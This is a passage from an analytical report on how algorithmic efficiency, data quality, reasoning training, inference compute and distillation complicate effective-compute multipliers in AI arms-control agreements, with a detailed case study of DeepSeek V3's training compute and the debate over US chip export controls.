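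Changing the baseline algorithm can change the size of a run's lead on a given test, but it cannot change which run is ahead, because any baseline needs more compute to match the better model. Two runs that are equal against one baseline are equal against all of them, but a 2 to 1 ratio against one baseline may be 3 to 1 against another. The parties need to agree on a baseline before they can calculate a multiplier, and an unequal parity ratio would be meaningless without that agreement.

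### Compute and algorithms improve together

Estimates from past models can also be biased because laboratories decide how much compute and data to use partly according to how good their methods are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can push the 2024 regression in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, some of their advantage will look like an effect of the data, and the estimate of progress will be too low. But if a laboratory with better methods can beat its competitors with less data, it may see no reason to collect more, and the estimate will then be too high.

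Whitfill thinks the second bias may be large. In experiments that vary the amount of data but keep the method fixed, the reducible part of the loss falls with data to the power of about 0.37. The regression gave an exponent of only about 0.04. The calculation of efficiency growth divides by this exponent, so a value nine times too small makes progress look about nine times too fast. Correcting the whole trend would reduce the estimated gain from 2.8× a year to about 1.12×.

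That is a rough first calculation, as Whitfill says, and the two exponents may differ for other reasons, such as the size of the models in each study. He also ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, with the true rate of improvement set at 45 percent a year. The regression gave 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ, but the problem applies to nearly every estimate that uses historical models. Gundlach and colleagues avoid it by running experiments in which they set the compute and the methods, which is an advantage of their approach despite the small size of their models.

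### Better algorithms or better data?

Ho doubts that algorithms alone could have improved as fast as the estimates suggest. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10× a year would imply a million-fold difference in efficiency, yet their designs are fairly similar. He thinks better training data explains a large part of the gain. Beren Millidge makes the same case in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, where he objects to using the term "algorithmic progress" for everything that compute does not explain.

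Patel and Han (2026) test this most directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe and one public text dataset. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, the improvement in data was worth 12.0× and the improvement in recipes 3.7×.

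Multiplying those gives 44×. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and data with the 2025 recipe and data, they found a gain of 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined architectural changes.

Patel and Han give good reasons not to apply the 12-to-3.7 split to the largest models. Carefully filtered text helps a small model a great deal because its capacity is limited, whereas a large model can absorb more low-quality text and still learn from the good parts. Many design improvements also matter mainly because they make very large runs possible, which a small experiment won't reveal. Their benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in English, and a programming test would have favoured different data. Small experiments may therefore overstate the value of better data at the frontier and understate the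 value of better architecture.

An agreement on effective compute would have to settle how to treat data. A reference algorithm that specifies only a model design is incomplete, because the same design can be several times more efficient when trained on better text. Distillation also complicates the accounting. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute, but most of that saving came from work the teacher's developer had already done.

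Byrnes tries to separate these sources of progress. He estimates that better core algorithms have contributed less than 10× since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, excluding the Transformer and the correction to the balance between model size and data. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small public project that matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better algorithms, 2.5× from using the hardware more fully and 8× from better data. Byrnes admits that he has no experience of training language models, and the breakdown is a guess that fits the total.

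Byrnes's warning about double-counting is more useful for an arms agreement. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger cluster is harder to run, so it achieves 40 percent of its rated speed instead of 60. Its engineers then get it back to 60 percent, which the company might call a 1.5× efficiency gain. An inspector who accepted the 1.5× and also counted the new chips at 60 percent of their rated speed would count the same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that something like this explains a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

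### Catching up is faster than leading

The highest estimates are catch-up rates, which differ from the frontier rate. The frontier rate is how quickly better methods improve the most capable models. Catching up is easier because later developers can train on the leading model's outputs and already know that the goal is achievable.

MIRI's figure of 60× a year comes from models released between 2023 and 2025, grouped by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of capability, MIRI draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the lines gives about 60× a year, and the median gives 16×. Individual lines range from about 2× to 30,000×, and some run through only two models. Ho regards the highest as obvious outliers and puts more trust in the median. Epoch AI's table of estimates lists MIRI's overall judgement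 as 20× a year, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 200×.

Critics argued that the average depended too much on models like xAI's Grok 3, whose developer had used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods. The next model to match Grok 3 would then look like a breakthrough. Leaving out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model reduced the average to 44× but left the median at 16×, so such models explain only a little of the result. It is harder to dismiss the objections that developers may have trained newer models with the benchmarks in mind, and that a count of training compute omits what reasoning models do while answering, which is much of their work.

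The choice of target can greatly change a catch-up rate, as *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found for image recognition. The compute needed to classify 60 percent of images correctly halved every 7.7 months. For 88 percent, close to the best performance of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, or about 20 days.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measures both kinds of progress in a single dataset of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Improvements shared across the field raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period, or roughly 3.5× a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed low score fell much further, by a factor of 50 among ten major developers and by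 nearly 8,000 with smaller developers included. Meanwhile, the compute used for the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute.

They also found large differences between developers. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times more efficiently and Microsoft 60.5 times more efficiently. Microsoft's figure is a reason for caution, because it doesn't show that Microsoft had the strongest models. Efficiency varied nearly as much within companies. After adjusting for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th. A national multiplier would have to average over these differences.

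### What the disagreement does to a parity ratio

If an agreement used a yearly rate of efficiency growth, any error in the rate would compound. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a rate of 2.1× a year, which multiplies efficiency by about 9 over three years. The eight-month doubling time in the 2024 regression implies 2.83× a year, which multiplies it by about 23. In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated 6× a year from combined benchmark scores, which multiplies it by about 216.

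Suppose States A and B start with equally good methods and keep the same number of equally good chips, but only B's methods improve. After three years, B's effective compute would be 9, 23 or 216 times A's, depending on which estimate is used. Restoring parity by limiting B's hardware would mean cutting its chips to 1/9, 1/23 or 1/216 of A's number.

| Yearly gain, B only | B's effective compute after three years, relative to A's | Chips B could hold for every 1,000 of A's |
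|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 9 to 1 | 108 |
| 2.83× | 23 to 1 | 44 |
| 6× | 216 to 1 | 5 |

If the parties assumed 2.83× a year and allowed B 44 chips for every 1,000 of A's, but the true rate was 6×, B would end up with about nine and a half times A's effective compute. If the true rate was 2.1×, B would have only about 40 percent of A's. Either state could reasonably refuse a formula with errors of that size. The catch-up rate of 60× a year would be even less suitable. It would imply a 216,000-fold gain over three years, but a follower can improve at that pace only until it reaches the leader.

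In reality both states' methods would improve, which makes the problem smaller. If their multipliers grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same whichever estimate is right. If A improved at 2.1× a year and B at 2.83×, B would gain a factor of about 2.4 relative to A over three years, which is serious but far less than 23. A parity ratio is therefore sensitive mainly to errors in the difference between the two rates, and the published estimates help least with that difference. A fixed compute cap is sensitive to the whole rate, because any improvement in methods lets a state do more with a run of the permitted size.

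Cutting hardware to offset a multiplier can also change the multiplier. Suppose B's new methods have the same kind of advantage over A's that Transformers have over LSTMs, with the exponents Gundlach and colleagues fitted. If B cut its chips to 44 for every 1,000 and its largest runs shrank in proportion, its multiplier would fall by more than two-thirds. B would then have less than a third of A's effective compute, even if the original estimate of its multiplier was right. To avoid this, the parties would have to measure B's multiplier at the size of the largest run B could still carry out after the cut.

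## What did DeepSeek V3 show about counting compute?

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called V3 and put the cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million. It released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. Days after that, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. Some commentators concluded that large amounts of computing power no longer mattered much. DeepSeek had published enough detail for outsiders to redo the arithmetic, so V3 is an unusually good test of what can and can't be learned from counting compute.

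### Checking the size of the run

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, so the standard formula yields

C ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), by DeepSeek researchers, also counts attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Its figure of about 250 billion operations per token brings the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

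The hardware figures give the same total. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Zhao and colleagues measured about 385 trillion useful operations per second on each chip. Multiplying that rate by the GPU time gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. All of these numbers come from DeepSeek, so the match shows that its account is consistent, but not that it is true.

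An outside calculation by Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, used the model's published dimensions to reach a total of 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Press concluded that the design "does not somehow evade previous scaling laws". His total is close partly by luck, because two of his choices push it in opposite directions. He counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, which halves the figure. He also assumes that DeepSeek did most of the training on passages of 32,000 tokens, when it used about 4,000, which raises the figure. An agreement that limited FLOP would have to settle such counting conventions in advance, because they can change a total by a factor of two. Press's formulas predict what a model costs to train, and he notes that they have no direct bearing on how well it performs.

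The $5.6 million is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Besides pretraining, those hours include 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer documents and 5,000 for post-training.

### V3 against Llama 3.1 405B

The natural comparison at the time was Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest open-weight model, which Meta had released five months earlier. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports training it on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 11.5 times V3's compute by the same formula. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek used on H800s.

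DeepSeek tested both models, before and after post-training:

| Test | Stage | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction (Pile, bits per byte, lower is better) | Pretrained | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | Pretrained | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Harder knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | Pretrained | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| Reading comprehension (RACE-High) | Pretrained | 56.8 | 51.3 |
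| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Pretrained | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) | Pretrained | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| Chinese-language exams (C-Eval) | Pretrained | 72.5 | 90.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Finished | 51.1 | 59.1 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | Finished | 24.5 | 42.0 |

DeepSeek does not seem to have understated Llama's performance, although it had an interest in its own model doing better. The scores it reported for the finished Llama on GPQA, MMLU and MMLU-Pro are identical to the ones Meta published.

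V3 therefore did about as well as Llama, and often much better, with less than a tenth of the compute. The multiplier depends on the test. Llama was 1.1 percent better at predicting text, which is equivalent to about 25 percent more compute under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, so V3's multiplier relative to Llama would be roughly 9. V3 was well ahead in mathematics and programming, and its multiplier there must be higher than 11.5. Some of that lead probably comes from the training text, since DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code compared with its previous model.

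### Where the saving came from

Meta's run took 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's and 11.5 times as many operations, so the chips in both runs worked at almost the same rate, about 340 trillion operations per second each. DeepSeek used fewer GPU-hours almost entirely because it performed fewer operations.

Mixture of experts accounts for most of the reduction. In nearly every layer, V3 has 257 small subnetworks, called experts. One of them processes every token, and a router picks eight of the other 256 based on how well they suit the token. This lets the model store information in 671 billion parameters while using about one in eighteen of them for each token. A dense model of the same total size would need about 18 times as many operations per token, but it would probably be a better model, so 18 overstates the gain.

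Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. Developers usually correct this by penalising imbalance during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable score that makes the router less likely to choose overloaded experts. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, this method raised the programming score from 40.2 to 46.3 with the same model size and data. The effect on other tests was mostly smaller, and the MMLU score fell by about a point.

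Latent attention saves memory when the model is in use. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has read so it doesn't have to recompute them. DeepSeek compresses these results to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama, according to Zhao and colleagues. This makes V3 much cheaper to run but does little to reduce the compute counted for training. It may even raise that count slightly, because DeepSeek recomputes some of the uncompressed values during training to save memory.

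V3 also does most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the more common 16-bit numbers. The number of operations stays the same, but each can in theory take half the time. DeepSeek first tried this on two smaller models, and their loss stayed within 0.25 percent of that of the 16-bit versions.

DeepSeek's chips worked no faster than Meta's, even though 8-bit arithmetic can double a chip's speed, probably because of the time spent on communication between chips. The model's experts sit on different chips, and each token has to travel to the ones that will process it. DeepSeek found that, without countermeasures, communication took about as long as computation. The H800 makes this harder, because Nvidia had cut the speed of its links to other chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek responded by sending each token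 to at most four servers and by scheduling communication to overlap with computation. Much of its celebrated engineering thus seems to have made up for slower links, a problem Meta did not have.

Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict the token after next as well as the next one. It adds a few operations in training but can improve the result. In DeepSeek's larger test, it raised the programming score from 44.5 to 53.7, while the MMLU score fell slightly from 67.5 to 66.6 and text prediction barely changed. A multiplier based on pretraining loss would therefore show almost no gain from this technique. The extra predictions can also make the finished model generate text faster, and DeepSeek reported about 1.8 times the usual speed.

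| Technique | Operations in training | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Far fewer per token | More communication between chips |
| Latent attention | About the same | Much less memory in use |
| 8-bit arithmetic | The same | Less time per operation, less memory |
| Overlapping communication | The same | Chips spend less time idle |
| Multi-token prediction | Slightly more | Better scores on most tests, faster output |

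Only mixture of experts lowers the FLOP count, so it matters which kind of limit states choose. Faster arithmetic and better scheduling would let a state do more under a cap on chips or GPU-hours, but not under a cap on FLOP.

### Did V3 break the link between compute and capability?

An 11.5-fold saving in five months would compound to about 350-fold in a year, far above even MIRI's catch-up rate of 60×. Llama was much more likely to have been well behind the best methods of its day. Meta chose a dense design over mixture of experts to keep training stable, and it kept post-training fairly simple for similar reasons. Llama's architecture was close to that of Llama 2, and Meta credited most of the improvement to better data and greater scale.

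V3's advantage in training compute per token depends heavily on which model it is compared with. It is almost tenfold over Llama but only 1.6-fold over Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from Alibaba. Zhao and colleagues put training compute at 394 billion operations per token for a dense Qwen model of this size and 2,448 billion for Llama. Qwen2.5 72B still beat Llama on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MATH in DeepSeek's tests. But it was considerably worse than both Llama and V3 at predicting text, so its efficiency depends on the test even more than V3's does.

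The more important comparison is with the best American models, whose developers did not publish their compute. In January 2025 Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that his company Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, 9 to 12 months earlier. He applied his guess of a fourfold gain a year, which seems to include hardware as well as algorithms, and judged that V3's weaker performance relative to the leading American models was equivalent to about a twofold difference in compute. A model that was a year newer and somewhat weaker should therefore have cost about eight times less. He concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

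Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, so V3 was on Amodei's trend if Sonnet cost that much and behind it if Sonnet cost less. This is a weak test, because the break-even cost would be about $23 million at 2.1× a year and about $67 million at 6×, and "a few" tens of millions could describe either. Amodei also runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls. CSIS likewise thought V3 was consistent with existing trends, and was more surprised that the company at the front of the trend was Chinese. That seems the best reading, though it depends on Sonnet's cost, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

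Even if V3 had departed from the trend, capability would still have depended on compute, because additional operations still help when methods improve. V3, for example, used about 60 percent more operations per token than its predecessor, V2, and did better on most tests. DeepSeek attributed the improvement to a larger model and more data as well as to better architecture and cleaner text.

### What the $5.6 million left out

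DeepSeek stated that its figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The run itself included no failed attempts, since it never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. But the technical report describes some of the preparation. DeepSeek tested 8-bit arithmetic, load balancing and multi-token prediction by training models about the size of V2 with and without each technique. These six runs covered about 4.2 trillion tokens in total. At 155 billion operations per token, Zhao and colleagues' figure for V2, they used about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or nearly a fifth of the compute for the final run. That total omits everything DeepSeek tried but did not describe.

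Accounts differ on post-training. CSIS describes the $5.6 million as the cost of pretraining alone, but DeepSeek's breakdown includes 5,000 GPU-hours, worth $10,000, for V3's own post-training. DeepSeek also used answers from an early version of R1 to teach V3 to reason, a form of distillation, but the breakdown has no separate entry for that version. DeepSeek did not disclose R1's compute. Amodei thought that turning V3 into R1 was probably very cheap, while the consultancy SemiAnalysis believed that generating the data for R1 took a considerable amount of compute.

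SemiAnalysis also made the best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total resources. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put DeepSeek's fleet at around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. It estimated that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with a further $944 million to operate them. DeepSeek shared these chips with its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading. CSIS repeats the estimate but notes that it relies on anonymous sources, and Amodei cautioned that the total might be wrong.

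If that estimate is roughly right, the remaining 30,000 or so chips were H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia could still sell to China. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) puts the H100's computational performance at 6.7 times the H20's, so the whole fleet was equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. Over a year, those would supply about 215 million GPU-hours, of which V3's final training run used 1.3 percent.

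Zhao and colleagues mention that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept one of DeepSeek's networks to just over 2,000 chips, although its design could have supported 16,384. DeepSeek could still have had a much larger fleet spread over several sites, but the limit suggests that it would have built a bigger training cluster if it could.

Much of the alarm in early 2025 came from comparing the cost of one Chinese training run with the total spending of American companies. Comparing single runs, or total chips, showed far smaller gaps. DeepSeek V3's run cost $5.6 million, while a comparable American run cost a few tens of millions. Amodei guessed that the major American laboratories each had at most two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek.

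### The argument over export controls

The United States had restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, and commentators drew opposite conclusions from V3 about whether the restrictions were working. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they might be speeding up China's AI development, because DeepSeek had to use its chips efficiently, while engineers with plenty of chips have little reason to. It added that Chinese companies could also buy chips on the black market or rent them in other countries. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the hardware and the more efficient algorithms.

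RAND responded that V3 revealed a mistake in the first version of the controls. The 2022 rules applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and link speed, so Nvidia reduced the link speed and went on selling chips, including the H800, that could calculate as fast as before. Washington did not ban the H800 until October 2023, after Chinese companies had bought large numbers. V3 therefore couldn't show what effective controls would do. Heim and Huang, in a guest article for ChinaTalk, add that controls act slowly, because existing data centres keep working and the shortage appears only when companies need to expand or replace them. Lennart Heim co-wrote both pieces, so they count as one view.

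RAND disputes the claim that scarcity breeds efficiency. It argues that American companies also work hard to save compute, and that a shortage of chips limits the experiments through which researchers find savings. If scarcity were an advantage, RAND argues, startups with few chips would be leading, not a company that had invested more than $500 million in them. Heim and Huang go further and suggest that a company may need many chips before it can learn to use fewer. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls began. Heim and Huang also expect any efficiency gain to help companies with larger clusters build stronger models.

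Sceptics of the controls can answer that the delay helps China. The Cipher Brief says the restrictions have accelerated China's drive to make its own chips. CSIS reports that Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. The Cipher Brief also quotes a supporter of the controls, who responds that they impose a large extra cost on China even with smuggling.

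Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips, so V3 alone can't settle the matter, but its design provides some evidence. Mixture of experts produced the largest saving, and it depends heavily on fast links between chips, which the H800 lacked. The controls therefore made DeepSeek's main technique harder to use. Brookings is still right that the restrictions shaped the work, because they clearly influenced where DeepSeek's engineers directed their effort. RAND's point about startups shows that compute helps researchers innovate, but it doesn't rule out that a company with thousands of chips might economise more when it can't buy others.

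DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the chip ban was a bigger problem than money. In remarks that Heim and Huang quote, he also estimated that his side needed twice the computing power to get the same results, and twice that again because it used data less efficiently. Heim and Huang call this a fourfold compute disadvantage, while CSIS attributes the extra compute to the weaknesses of the H800. At least the doubling for data sounds like a lower efficiency multiplier, not a shortage of chips. Strikingly, Liang rated the company that became famous for its efficiency as less efficient than its American rivals.

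### Which count misled, and in which direction

The FLOP count of the final run made V3 look weaker than it was. An inspector who took Llama as the reference and gave every developer a multiplier of 1 would have put V3's effective compute at less than a tenth of Llama's, when the two models were roughly equal. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have prohibited Llama but permitted V3.

The cost of the final run greatly understated DeepSeek's resources, which made its methods look extraordinarily efficient. In a parity ratio, overrating the methods would do more damage than underrating the resources. Suppose negotiators had taken the comparison with Llama at face value and given China a multiplier of 11.5 relative to the United States. They would have allowed China 87 chips for every 1,000 American ones. If Amodei was right that V3 was on trend at best, DeepSeek's methods were no better than those of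 the leading American laboratories, and the correct multiplier was about 1.

The estimate of DeepSeek's whole chip fleet would have misled an inspector least. It came from anonymous sources and combined chips of very different quality, but unlike the $5.6 million training cost, it correctly placed DeepSeek among the well-equipped laboratories.

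## What else separates a state's capability from its training compute?

DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to work out its training compute. Most leading developers don't publish that much, so analysts have to estimate it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that estimates for the company's models had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a post that many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

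### Why outsiders overestimated Claude

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He revised his guess in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion of the disclosure. His estimates rest partly on prices: he looks for a number of active parameters that would let Anthropic run the model at a plausible profit. He then assumes a number of training tokens per parameter, r. Since D = r × N, the standard formula becomes

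C ≈ 6 × r × N²

Nesov's earlier figures were 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which give 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He now suggests 450 billion and 60, which give 7.3 × 10²⁵. The total fell fourfold because he halved the tokens per parameter and cut the parameter count, which the formula squares, by nearly a third. His hardware estimate only halved, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because he now thinks Anthropic used slower 16-bit arithmetic.

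The disclosure changes how efficient Anthropic's methods appear to be, but not how capable the released Claude models appear, since anyone can test them. If the true compute is a quarter of the estimate, the efficiency multiplier is four times as high. Overestimating compute would matter more for a secret model. Suppose inspectors believed that a model as good as Opus 4 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and then found that a rival had done a training run of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They would conclude that the rival was well behind, when it might already have a model that good.

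Nesov cautions that "most" allows exceptions. The largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Opus 5.5 probably did too. Before the disclosure, a LessWrong discussion, *My picture of the present in AI*, included an estimate that Mythos was big enough to make use of 10²⁷ FLOP. The forum user backslashN thought Anthropic's news was very bad for agreements that depend on verifying compute, such as the Plan A proposal. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP.

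A developer whose training runs are small may still have a large compute budget. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $160 million, or less than 2 percent of that bill, at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed and the speed its chips achieved. Much of the rest goes on serving customers. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, but 机器之心 reports that he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

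### Reasoning training

Developers now make much of their progress after pretraining. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the value of this training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025).

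Ho and Berg assumed that OpenAI had built o1 on GPT-4o. Using OpenAI's other models, they fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores, then read off the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pretraining compute to match o1. They also compared two versions of Claude Sonnet and used two mathematics benchmarks. Their central estimate was about 10×, with a range from 1× to 100×.

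They thought the reasoning models had probably taken less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they came from. On that estimate, an inspector would have recorded an increase of less than 20 percent, while the gain on these tests was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

Ho and Berg call parts of their method "quite suspicious". They had few models to work with, guessed which reasoning model came from which earlier one, and ignored other improvements that OpenAI may have made at the same time. The equivalent pretraining run might be impossible, because there may not be enough text for it. The gain also varied by task. One version of Claude gained four times as much on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models barely improved on a creative writing test or on guessing where a photograph was taken, and about 10 percent of the benchmarks Ho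 and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement.

The method doesn't yield a figure for DeepSeek's R1 because an early version of R1 helped train V3, so comparing the two would miss part of the gain.

Post-training has since become a larger part of model development. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The size of a rival state's pretraining run is therefore a poorer guide to its capability than it was in 2023. Counting post-training compute as well helps only a little, because the same amount of compute can improve a model much more in one stage than in the other.

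### Compute spent on answering

Reasoning models also use more compute to run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and turning on extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the total gain to the training and half to the longer answers. The two effects multiply, so a tenfold gain would mean about threefold from each.

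Training compute does not include the compute used to run a model after training. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 500-token answer and 2 × 10¹⁵ to write one 20 times longer. Writing three billion of the longer answers would use as much compute as training the model on 10 trillion tokens.

Suppose two states have identical copies of a model, and so the same training compute, but one has ten times as many chips to run it on. That state can run ten times as many copies, or give each copy ten times as long to think. Going by the Claude figures, the extra thinking time might be worth somewhat less than a threefold increase in pretraining compute, and only on tasks that reward reasoning. This is a small gain for ten times the chips, but a cap on training runs would not affect it, whereas a limit on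 each state's total computing capacity would.

The advantage on any given task may be temporary. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks has depended on more expensive models, but they also find that the price of reaching a fixed score falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In a year or two, the poorer state may be able to afford a level of performance that only the richer state can afford to use widely now.

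### Distillation

A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, benefits from compute that somebody else paid for. For much of 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of doing this without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate technique that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but said these companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

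In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September it had blamed seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba campaign, which reportedly targeted Claude's written reasoning, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). American government agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory the same month, and OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models, which Ruberry (2026) covered in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

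China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. Some independent researchers were also sceptical when American officials accused Moonshot over its Kimi K3 model in July. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that they pointed to a lack of evidence and to the model's technical innovations.

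The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since Chinese companies could have distilled Claude on a large scale and also made important innovations of their own. Separating their contributions would require knowing how much worse the Chinese models would be without the American outputs, which the accusations don't address. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

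The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the student model gained, because a model can learn far more from a well-chosen worked solution than from a page of ordinary web text. If each of the 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, which is only an assumption, they would total about 300 billion tokens, or 2 percent of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. With Nesov's guess of 450 billion active parameters, Claude would have used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to write them, less than a tenth of V3's training compute. The student's gain could be much larger than you would expect from either figure.

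Unusual efficiency does not prove distillation either. A commenter in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* agrees that distillation explains part of the high efficiency of Qwen and R1, but cites a similar advantage without it. Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of the compute. None of the three relied on distillation, and the commenter could find no obvious algorithmic reason for the gap.

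A multiplier that includes distillation is hard to use in an agreement because it depends partly on the other side. Suppose State B trains a model on State A's outputs with 2 units of compute, and the model matches what the reference algorithm would achieve with 10. B's measured multiplier is 5. If B's own methods would have given it a multiplier of only 2, A could cut B's effective compute on the next run from 10 to 4 by blocking access to A's models, even though B's chips and researchers hadn't changed.

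### Chinese and American models on one scale

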